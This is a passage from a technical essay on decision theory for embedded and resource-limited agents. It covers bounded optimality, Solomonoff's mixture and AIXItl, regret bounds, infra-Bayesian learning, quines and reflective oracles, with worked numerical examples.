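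*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) has a milder result. If an agent plans with a fixed method that always finishes in a practical time, it can also decide in a practical time when to use that method. But the proof shows that this decision is in the same complexity class as planning itself, so an agent that tries to save effort by first working out whether to plan might use as much effort on that question as on the plan.

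Conitzer and Sandholm say that their results are not an argument against metareasoning, and they are right that worst cases leave plenty of room for good approximations. They suggest further research on, among other things, algorithms for "meta-metareasoning", which would add another level to the regress.

### Ranking programs instead of thoughts

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed looking for the best program rather than the best act or the best series of computations. They observe that an agent can always take the best act only in trivial environments, because choosing takes time. A program that eventually finds the act that would have been best may be useless, such as a chess program that chooses the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Selecting the best computations for each decision also takes time. Designers directly control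 only the program, not the agent's acts or computations.

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value among all the programs that its machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

M is the machine, L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average value of the outcomes when M runs program l in those environments. Slow thinking lowers V without a separate penalty for time, since a chess program that runs out of time loses the game. This holds at every level of thinking, including thinking about how to think, so the definition doesn't need another level to account for the effort spent at the level below.

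A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which. They turn to a much simpler machine, which sorts mail, to find a bounded-optimal program and prove that it is one.

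The machine scans the zip code on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Each of its recognition rules has a running time and a quality, which is the rule's chance of choosing the right bin. The designer fixes the order in which the machine runs the rules. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the highest-quality rule that has finished. If letters arrive at known intervals, the best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time.

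Now suppose letters arrive irregularly, and the next is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The machine has a 2-second rule of quality 0.2, a 5-second rule of quality 0.5 and a 7-second rule of quality 0.7. The 7-second rule finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives a weak answer from second 2 and a better one from second 7, which is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second rule alone does equally well, and no sequence of these rules does better.

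A sequence can beat any single rule when there are more rules to choose from. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive rate of arrivals, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrivals became less regular.

### Deadlines that nobody knows in advance

The best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly faster one, which makes exact bounded optimality a fragile property. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n<sub>0</sub>,

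$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. The program therefore needs at most a constant-factor speed-up to match any rival's worst-case value. Computer scientists already judge ordinary algorithms this way, ignoring constant factors in running time.

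The looser standard lets Russell and Subramanian build a program that handles a deadline it doesn't know in advance. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds, and so on, doubling each time. When the deadline arrives, it uses the best answer it has. The runs through the 8-second one take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, so a machine four times as fast finishes them in less than 4. If the deadline falls between seconds 4 and 8, the fast machine already has an answer as good as the original machine could have produced in 8 seconds. The same reasoning works at every scale, so a fourfold speed-up always makes up for not knowing the deadline.

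An agent can't make itself four times faster, however. With the three mail-sorting rules, the doubling program runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second rule for both the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the 7-second rule for the 8-second deadline. This takes 11 seconds on the original machine and 2.75 seconds on one four times as fast. The original machine therefore never gets beyond the 2-second rule before the next letter arrives, and it earns 0.16 instead of 0.25. For an agent limited to its own machine, the theorem guarantees only that it does as well as the best program would on a machine a quarter as fast. The program must also be given a signal when the deadline arrives or, if an answer steadily loses value as time passes, a figure for how good an answer to wait for.

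### A price on departing from the default

Few agents could search even a tiny fraction of the programs that fit in 8 megabytes. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, build the limits on search into the objective. The agent has a default policy Q, which gives the probability of each option before it has thought about this particular choice. It may depart from the default, but each departure has a price. It chooses new probabilities P to maximize

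$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum is the average utility of the options. The second measures how much information it takes to get from Q to P. The number α sets the relative weight of the two sums, and a higher α reduces the penalty for departing from Q. Multiplying each default probability by e<sup>αU(x)</sup> and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the best P.

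Suppose an agent picks at random by default from a huge number of options, a tenth of them worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. At α = 1 it picks a good option 23% of the time, and at α = 5 it does so 94% of the time. It can get exactly these probabilities without comparing the options by drawing one at random, accepting it with probability e<sup>α(U−1)</sup>, and drawing again if it rejects it. This takes 2.3 draws on average at α = 1 and 9.4 at α = 5. Ortega and colleagues ran a similar search over a million policies and found that the effort grew roughly in proportion to α, while each increase in α improved the result by less. The total number of policies doesn't affect the effort if the proportion of good ones stays the same.

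This agent never has to deliberate about how long to deliberate, because α and the default determine how hard it searches. Both come from outside the calculation, so in nostalgebraist's terms they belong to the agent's boundary. Information is also only a proxy for effort, because two departures from the default that take the same amount of information may need very different amounts of time or memory on a real machine.

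### Human shortcuts as good programs

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Griffiths, in *Humans*, calls the approach resource rationality and says it is closely related to Russell's bounded optimality. A researcher specifies a task, the mental operations available to people, and the time and attention each one takes, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. Thorstad's hotel guest, for example, booked a mediocre room and missed a much better one. A researcher using this approach would ask whether any other rule she could follow, with similar time and attention, would do better on average over many such searches.

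Researchers can also work out strategies for people to adopt. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats deciding how to decide as a decision process in which each computation carries a penalty and the final plan earns a reward. A computer can search for a solution to this process, which is a strategy that a person could follow without having to find it themselves.

The weak point of such analyses is the list of costs. If researchers can adjust the costs until the best strategy matches what people do, the match shows very little. Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximizes. Calling a shortcut resource-rational is therefore informative only if there is evidence for the costs other than the behavior they are meant to explain.

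### Who does the maximizing

In all this work, the agent rarely does the maximizing itself. The designer of the mail sorter works out the best sequence of rules and installs it. The psychologist calculates the best strategy and then checks whether people use it. The sorter contains no representation of other sequences or of how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and say that an agent need not represent it.

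A bounded-optimal agent therefore need not know that it is one. Suppose one factory calculates the best sequence of rules and another copies it from a machine whose manual is lost. The two sorters are equally bounded-optimal, and neither could explain why. Requiring a sorter to justify its program could even make the program worse. If the sorter spent the first second of each letter confirming that its program was the right one, the 2-second rule would finish at second 3 and the 5-second rule at second 8. The program would then be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20 instead of 0.25.

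The agent could check its program once, overnight, when no letters are arriving. To do so, it would need to know the quality and running time of each rule, the pattern of arrivals and the value of each outcome. It could learn some of this from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best possible rule with that running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most 0.04. But in their setting the learning algorithm is outside the agent, and the environment stays the same during learning. They expect that if the agent did its own learning, and its program were too small to hold everything useful, it might never settle on one best program and might have to keep rewriting its program as it went out of date.

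Bounded optimality also leaves the agent partly outside its world. The machine is finite and slow, which is more realistic than AIXI, but it still exchanges observations and actions with an environment that can't alter its program. The designer needs a probability for every environment the agent might face. An agent applying the definition to itself would have to supply those probabilities, and so would rely on a judgment that the definition doesn't cover.

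### The backlog of fast decisions

Even an agent with good probabilities would face nostalgebraist's backlog of fast choices it has not yet justified. If it made 1,000 choices a second and checked one a second, it would have 3,596,400 unchecked choices after an hour. Checking them would take more than 41 days, even if it stopped acting.

The agent could check a random sample instead. Suppose it finds fault with 36 of its 3,600 checked choices, or 1%. It can then be fairly confident that between 0.7% and 1.3% of all its choices were faulty. That is between 24,000 and 48,000 choices in the hour, of which the agent could identify only 36. Even if the sample contained no faults, about 3,000 of the 3.6 million choices could still be bad. If one choice in a million was disastrous, the sample would have less than a 0.4% chance of including one.

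Bounded optimality is a claim about average performance, which is also the kind of claim a sample can support. The best mail-sorting program sends some letters to the wrong bin, and the proof that it is best does not justify those particular decisions. Russell and Subramanian regard this as unavoidable. They find it hard to see how an agent could justify a second-best computation by considering only the decision at hand. The justification has to come from the program that produces such computations across all the situations the agent may meet.

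Assessing rules instead of choices would shrink the backlog. If all 1,000 choices a second came from the same 50 rules, and each rule took a minute to assess, the agent could assess all the rules in 50 minutes. That would justify each rule for the kind of situation in which the agent assessed it. But the agent would still have to recognize, 1,000 times a second, which kind of situation it was in, and each recognition would be another fast choice.

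Nostalgebraist granted that a theory of good fast choices might compress into something that runs as fast as the choices are made. Russell and Wefald's Othello program is a modest example. They did part of the metareasoning in advance, so that during a game the program could estimate the value of each search step with little computation. The estimates relied on the one-step assumption, which they had shown to be false in general, but they defended the estimates on the grounds that the program won.

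## Ideal rules that search over every practical strategy

Russell and Subramanian defined the best program for a machine but left a designer to find it. Other theories build the search into the rule, so that the agent considers every strategy and follows the ones that do best. Nostalgebraist criticized these theories in a 2018 comment on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*.

Let S be the set of practical strategies, those an agent could actually carry out, and let R be the rule "find the best strategy in S, given your observations, and follow it". Many theories replace the single best strategy with an average weighted by past performance, but the argument is the same. R does about as well as the best strategy in S because it can draw on all of them. But R is usually not in S, because searching all of S is usually impractical. Logical induction, for example, is competitive with methods that run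 in polynomial time, but takes longer than polynomial time to run. Theorists usually accept this because they are describing ideal behavior.

Nostalgebraist objected that any agent someone can build is a single member of S. Suppose a machine can do a million steps of computation per decision, so S contains every program that needs at most a million steps. R would have to run them all. The machine could instead run a thousand programs of slightly under a thousand steps each and follow the best. But that procedure also takes at most a million steps, so it is already in S, and it doesn't search the rest of S. Any comparing or averaging that the machine has time for happens inside some member of S. R adds only the benefit of searching further than the machine can, so it provides no guidance that the agent could follow.

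He also denied that good agents even approximate R. A skilled chess player makes much the same moves as someone who consulted every possible chess player and weighted their suggestions by past results, but she doesn't consult anyone. Her moves resemble R's because R gives more weight to the suggestions of good players, so the resemblance doesn't explain her skill.

A reader replied that chess programs do seem to approximate an ideal. The ideal program would search every line of play to the end of the game, and real ones search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. Nostalgebraist answered that many different series can approach the same ideal, and some are much better than others when cut short. He compared them to series for π. For example, ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.042, while ten terms of 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + … give 3.1418. Both series approach π, so their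 limit can't explain why one is more accurate after ten terms. Hutter similarly observes that a chess player who relies on brute-force search in a reasonable time plays very badly.

### Solomonoff's mixture

Nostalgebraist's main example of R was the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s, which AIXI uses to weigh possible worlds. The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence, and S is the set of all computable ways of doing so. Solomonoff's mixture gives a string x the probability

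$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes every program p whose output begins with x, weighted by its length as in AIXI. The result is also a weighted average of all the computable probability distributions, among others. If ν is one of these distributions and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for it, then, up to a constant factor,

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

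This is the dominance inequality. It holds because every term in the average is positive or zero, so the total is at least as large as any one term.

The inequality limits the number of bad predictions. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, that program is one of the terms in the sum, so ξ never gives the sequence a probability below 2<sup>−100</sup>. Whenever the mixture gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, its probability for the whole sequence at least halves. That can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. Hutter states the limit in terms of squared errors, where x<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the bits before bit t and K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence:

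$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(1 - \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$$

For K = 100, the squared errors add up to at most 35 over an infinite sequence. A similar bound applies if the sequence is random and its probabilities are computable. With K still at 100, if a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make 10,000 errors, the mixture would make at most about 1,800 more on average. If that predictor would make a million errors, the mixture would average at most about 16,800 more.

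This mixture makes AIXI impossible to compute exactly. Finding ξ(x) would require determining which programs ever print x. Some run for an extremely long time first, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that never print it. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it prints x. The total rises toward ξ(x), but there is no general way to compute how much is missing. Mathematicians call a quantity enumerable if a computer can approach it from below in this way.

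One reader used this property to argue against nostalgebraist. Solomonoff's mixture combines all the enumerable semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than one. The mixture is itself an enumerable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it dominates, and the theory doesn't compare it only with weaker rivals. The reader was right about this, but R belongs to S here only because S now includes predictors that no computer can calculate. Hutter notes that if S contains only distributions that a computer can calculate within a fixed time, no member of S dominates all the others.

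### Why strong predictors are complicated

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof that no computable predictor can match Solomonoff's mixture. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the bits before it, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

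Legg concludes that a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. Otherwise, the sequence that defeats it would be among them. By "learns" he means only that the predictor eventually stops making errors, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated its beginning.

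Legg also shows that predictors of roughly the minimum complexity exist. His method runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts with one whose output matches the data. The number of these programs that produce infinite sequences determines how long to wait for the slower ones, and no general method can calculate that number.

Above a certain strength, no one can even prove that a particular predictor is that strong. Imagine a program that searches through the proofs in some formal system until it finds one showing that some predictor learns all sequences of up to a million bits of complexity, then prints that predictor. The program must contain the rules of the formal system and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If the rest takes 1,000 bits, the program is a 1,020-bit description of the predictor. But such a predictor can't have a description much shorter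 than a million bits, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems this problem begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

An agent could therefore be an extremely strong predictor and have no proof of it. The sequences that cause the difficulty are unusual, because computing them takes an enormous amount of time. Legg shows that a single short program can learn any sequence whose first n bits can be computed in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps for all large enough n. But that program is too slow for an agent with limited time. To predict the 51st bit, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2<sup>51</sup> steps each, about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps in all.

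### What AIXItl has to pay

When Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI, the best result he could imagine was an agent that takes time t per cycle and does at least as well as every other agent that takes time t. He warned that no such agent may exist, in which case R is again outside S, and he settled for the much slower AIXItl.

Before it acts, AIXItl searches all strings of a certain length for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. In each cycle it runs all of them for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, AIXItl could follow a bad program because its estimate was inflated.

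This takes time of the order t·2<sup>l</sup>, so a cycle could last nearly 35,000 years if t is one second and l is 40 bits, the length of five typed characters. The proof search takes far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

Even then, AIXItl may not match an agent that acts well but can't support its actions with a high, provable estimate of reward. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, an agent could act well without justifying its actions in some way. But he accepts that the justification might not translate into such an estimate in a reasonable time. We can therefore conclude little from his theorem about the fast heuristics that most interested nostalgebraist.

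### A thousand strategies, run together or one at a time

Nostalgebraist allowed for a more modest theory. A rule that searches a set of strategies can be practical if the set is small enough to leave out some practical strategies, including the rule itself. Computer scientists have good rules of this kind.

For example, an agent might have N = 1,000 strategies and T = 1,000,000 rounds, with each strategy losing between 0 and 1 per round. The agent starts by giving every strategy equal weight. In each round it follows one strategy, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies each strategy's weight by e<sup>−η × loss</sup>. A good value for η here is about 0.0074. With that value, a strategy that has lost 1,000 more than another has a weight about 1,700 times smaller.

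The proof that this works resembles the one for Solomonoff's mixture. The total weight can't fall below the weight of the best strategy, but it shrinks whenever the agent can expect to lose. If L is the agent's average total loss and L* is that of the best strategy, then

$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N} \quad\text{when}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}$$

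The agent's regret is therefore at most about 1,858, or less than 0.002 per round. The bound holds for any fixed table of losses.

However, the agent has to run all 1,000 strategies in every round to find out what each would have lost. If it runs only one, it sees only that strategy's loss, which makes this a bandit problem. Dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that strategy gives estimates that are right on average but very noisy for strategies the agent rarely tries. The standard bound on regret becomes √(2TN ln N), which is about 117,500, or 63 times as large. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses a looser version with 7 in place of 2, which gives about 219,900.

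Longer lists widen the gap. An agent that could run 2<sup>100</sup> strategies in every round would have a regret of at most 5,900, but no agent could run that many. If the agent runs one strategy at a time, the bound is useless for lists of more than about 47,000 strategies, because it exceeds a million, the most the agent could lose.

If the list is short, the agent can defend its policy by citing a theorem whose guarantee applies to a rule it can run. But the theorem doesn't justify the choice of list. The machine with a million steps per decision could use this method to do nearly as well as the best of a thousand short programs, but a single program that used all million steps might do much better than any of them.

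### When the world reacts to the agent

The theorem also takes the losses in each round as given, whatever the agent did earlier. Arora and colleagues argue that ordinary regret becomes misleading when the world reacts to the agent. It then compares the agent with an impossible rival, one that secretly takes different actions while the world goes on responding to the agent's original ones. They propose measuring policy regret instead:

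$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_t)\Big] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \ldots, y)$$

Here X<sub>t</sub> is the agent's action in round t, and the loss f<sub>t</sub> can depend on all its actions so far. The second sum is what the agent would have lost if it had taken action y in every round and the world had reacted to that.

Ordinary regret and policy regret can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose an agent plays a million rounds against an opponent who cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent loses 0.4 if both cooperate, 0.7 if both defect, 1 if only it cooperates and nothing if only it defects. Always cooperating loses 400,000 in total, and always defecting loses about 700,000. Yet the defector has no ordinary regret, because defecting was the better reply to each of the opponent's moves. The cooperator's ordinary regret is 400,000,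 because it could have defected against an opponent who cooperated every time. Policy regret ranks them correctly, with zero for the cooperator and about 300,000 for the defector. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

But no method can keep policy regret low in every reactive world. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, one action is a trap. If the agent takes it in the first round, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two actions, at least one has a 50% chance or more of being the agent's first choice, and that one can be the trap. Over a million rounds, the agent's expected policy regret is then at least about 500,000, though its ordinary regret is zero. The predator in nostalgebraist's parable was a similar trap, because the agent could not recover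 from being eaten.

An agent can do better if its actions affect the world only briefly. Arora and colleagues have it repeat each action for a batch of rounds, so that actions from earlier batches affect only the first few rounds. With ten actions, a million rounds and a world that responds only to the current action and the one before it, their bound on ordinary regret is about 12,700. Using batches of 18 rounds, they get a bound of about 109,000 on policy regret. To use this defense, the agent must assume that the effects of its past mistakes will end.

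### Guarantees from partial descriptions

Bayesian agents usually need a grain of truth, meaning they must give the true world positive probability from the start. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why this is difficult when the world contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not be in H. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob faces an opponent he had ruled out. Reflective oracles, a theoretical device for agents that reason about their equals, have brought some progress.

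Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have worked on since 2020, lets hypotheses be incomplete instead. For each action x, a hypothesis h gives a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes, without saying which one applies. The agent values an action by its worst expected reward across that set:

$$v_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r], \qquad R_T = T \max_x v_{h^*}(x) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

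Here r is the reward and h* is the true hypothesis. The regret R<sub>T</sub> compares the agent's total reward with the reward it could have guaranteed itself if it had known h*. That guaranteed reward may be much less than the most it could have earned.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. One slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round for unknown reasons. However well the first machine does, the agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. If the first paid 0.7 on average for a thousand rounds and the second paid 0.4, the agent would earn 300 less than it could have, but its regret by this definition would be zero. Aryal and colleagues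 consider it correct never to switch, since whatever sets the probabilities could be luring the agent into a worse choice.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves bounds on this kind of regret for problems where the agent chooses among actions whose outcomes it only partly knows. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the bounds to a wider class of problems, including some where an action changes the situation the agent faces next. That paper doesn't address how much computation an agent would need.

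Kosoy and Pathak found a case that an agent can handle in practical time. The actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect an action to its average outcome. The agent summarizes what it has learned about the equations as an ellipsoid. It repeats the most promising action until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T, and regret grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible rate. But small changes make the problem NP-hard. For example, if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, finding the best action is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis.

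These guarantees still require the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list, but this requirement is much weaker when a hypothesis can be partial. An agent far smaller than its world can't store a complete description of it, but it can store the claim that the second machine pays at least 40% of the time. The safest hypothesis is that anything might happen, which is certain to be true but guarantees nothing. The agent therefore has to decide how much to claim, because claims that are easier to defend give weaker guarantees.

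Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested how its caution affected its regret. The agent chose between two machines that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but in risky worlds it occasionally lost 1,000 on the better machine. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct figure. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct figure.

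The infra-Bayesian agent also did well in a game where its reward depended on a prediction of its policy, but it knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues say that their bounds on regret still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their results show that such an agent can run on small problems, but not yet that it learns well on larger ones.

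### Practical search and limited resources

Several readers thought nostalgebraist had underrated search. One pointed out that engineers already search over strategies. In neural architecture search, for example, a program tests a small sample of neural network designs and uses the results to decide which to try next. Nostalgebraist replied that practical experience usually comes before the ideal theory. People knew to change their minds after surprising evidence before anyone wrote down Bayes' theorem, and researchers didn't derive neural networks from Bayesian principles. He compared the ideal theories to the advice "do the most rational thing, and also, remember to stay hydrated". Successful behavior will usually fit this advice, but only because of the first part.

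Ideals have sometimes led to practical methods, though. Another reader gave the example of working out a camera's motion in computer vision, which is very hard in its ideal formulation. Engineers add simplifying assumptions until they have a fast method, and they check those assumptions first when it fails. The same reader mentioned a system that spends all night planning routes for mail trucks. A search too slow for a driver may be practical for the planner. R can therefore be useful when the searcher has far more time than the agent that will use the strategy. The driver can defend the route by citing the planner's search, but the planner still has to defend the way it searches.

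A third reader argued that the problem nostalgebraist had found comes from limited resources and is unrelated to an agent being part of its world. Versions of AIXI with reflective oracles can exist inside an uncomputable world and reason about one another. Nostalgebraist hadn't known of these results and agreed that they mattered. He distinguished a theory that applies to agents as powerful as the ideal from one that applies to agents of any power. He wrote that reflective AIXI can explain why reflective AIXI is well designed, but not why a real robot is or isn't.

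The third reader seems right about the cause, since following R would also take too much computation for an outside agent with a slow computer. The argument still applies to an embedded agent because it is always short of resources. However, even with unlimited computing power, an embedded agent would have to represent a world that contains itself.

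## How an agent can contain a model of itself

An agent can have a complete description of its policy and still be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose it receives ten observations, each 0 or 1, and then takes one of two actions. A policy gives an action for each of the 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible policies, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, far too many to compare. A single policy is easy to store as a table with 1,024 entries, but the table doubles with every further observation and would have about 10<sup>30</sup> entries after 100. An agent with a long history therefore has to store its policy as a program, such as "go left if there were more 1s than 0s".

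The program determines every entry in the table, but the agent has to run it to learn what they are. To check whether any sequence would make it go right, the agent might have to run the program on every sequence.

### A program that contains its own text

It may seem that a program can't contain its own complete text, because that text would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review the standard solution, which programmers call a quine. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

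```
c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with %r marking the gap where the template itself belongs. The last instruction fills the gap with the template and prints the result. The program doesn't need an endless series of copies because it uses the same text twice, once as a pattern to fill in and once as the material that fills it. John von Neumann used this method in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. One part of the machine follows the instructions on a tape, and another part copies the tape without interpreting it.

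In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result. Let f be any computable procedure that turns one program text into another and always finishes. Then some program e behaves exactly like f(e). To construct it, let d(u) be a program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a program and runs that too. Let v be a program that turns any text u into f(d(u)), and let e = d(v). If φ<sub>e</sub> stands for what program e computes, then

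$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{d(v)} = \varphi_{\varphi_v(v)} = \varphi_{f(d(v))} = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

If f turns each text x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. If f(x) is instead a program that uses x in some other calculation, then e does that calculation on its own text. Programmers can therefore write any program as if it had access to its own text.

The text of an agent's program can include the rules by which it chooses and improves its strategies, so an agent that contains this text has an exact version of its overall policy rather than a simplified one. This partly answers nostalgebraist's question about representing an overall policy. Demski and Garrabrant argued that an agent can't fit inside its own head, but they had in mind a model of every detail, including the current contents of the agent's memory. A program's text can be much shorter than the memory the program uses.

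### Why an agent can't see its choice early

Having its own source code doesn't let an agent find out its next choice in advance. Suppose it normally takes 1,000 steps to choose, and then discovers a routine that always gives the same answer in 100. If it acts on the routine's answer to save 900 steps, the routine becomes its way of choosing, and it again has no general way to learn its choice sooner. It can still make rough forecasts.

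Simulation doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates its own first T steps. Cutland called this program "introspection". If simulating one step takes ten steps, the program needs 10,000 steps to simulate its first 1,000. In those 1,000 steps, the simulated copy simulates only about 100 steps of a further copy. The copy is still in the middle of its simulation, so the program's simulation never reaches what it does afterward.

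An agent can defeat any prediction of its behavior that it can consult. It could run a prediction routine on its own code and then do the opposite of what the routine predicts, so that the routine either gives a wrong answer or never finishes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will look at the map and build something else. An observer with a faster computer could still predict the agent perfectly by keeping the result private.

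### An oracle that can answer at random

In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles, imaginary devices that predict what programs will do, even when those programs consult the same oracle. A clear definition comes from Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Let T be a program that can flip coins and consult the oracle, and that outputs 0 or 1 if it finishes. The query (T, x, p) asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability above p. O(T, x, p) is the probability that the oracle answers yes, and it must satisfy two conditions:

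$$\Pr[T(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\Pr[T(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

The oracle must return yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. In all other cases it may return either answer or pick one at random. For example, if a program outputs 1 with a probability of 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the oracle must return yes for every p below 0.7 and no for every p above it. When p is exactly 0.7, it can return either answer.

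A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong to always say yes, because the program would then never output 1, and wrong to always say no, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and at the threshold the definition allows either answer. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 70% of the time, so that the program output 1 in the remaining 30%.

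Letting the oracle randomize its answers removes the paradox. As its chance of answering yes rises from 0 to 1, the contrarian's chance of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so at some point it equals the threshold. A fixed-point argument extends this to all programs and queries together, showing that there is always a set of answers that is correct even though the programs' outputs depend on it.

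The oracle also has some freedom in its answers when a program may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. Asked whether the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle must answer yes when p is below 0.2 and no when p is above 0.5, but it may give either answer when p is in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the oracle settles on one number in that range, such as 0.4, and answers as if it were the true probability of a 1. An agent can find this number by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, and ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth. The agent never has to run the program it asks about, so it can ask about its own program without simulating itself endlessly.

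No physical computer could contain a reflective oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's chance of saying yes, instead of only receiving a yes or a no, it could do the opposite with certainty, and no consistent answer would remain. However, Leike and colleagues prove that a computer can approach such an oracle in the limit. The computer lists all the queries. At stage k it chooses answers to the first k, rounded to multiples of 2<sup>−k</sup>, and tests them by running those k programs for k steps. It moves on to the next query if the answers are consistent, and goes back to change an earlier answer if it can't find a consistent way to continue. The answers eventually settle, but the computer can never determine when they have. The search is also very large, with about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets of answers at stage 10 alone.

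### A grain of truth about equals

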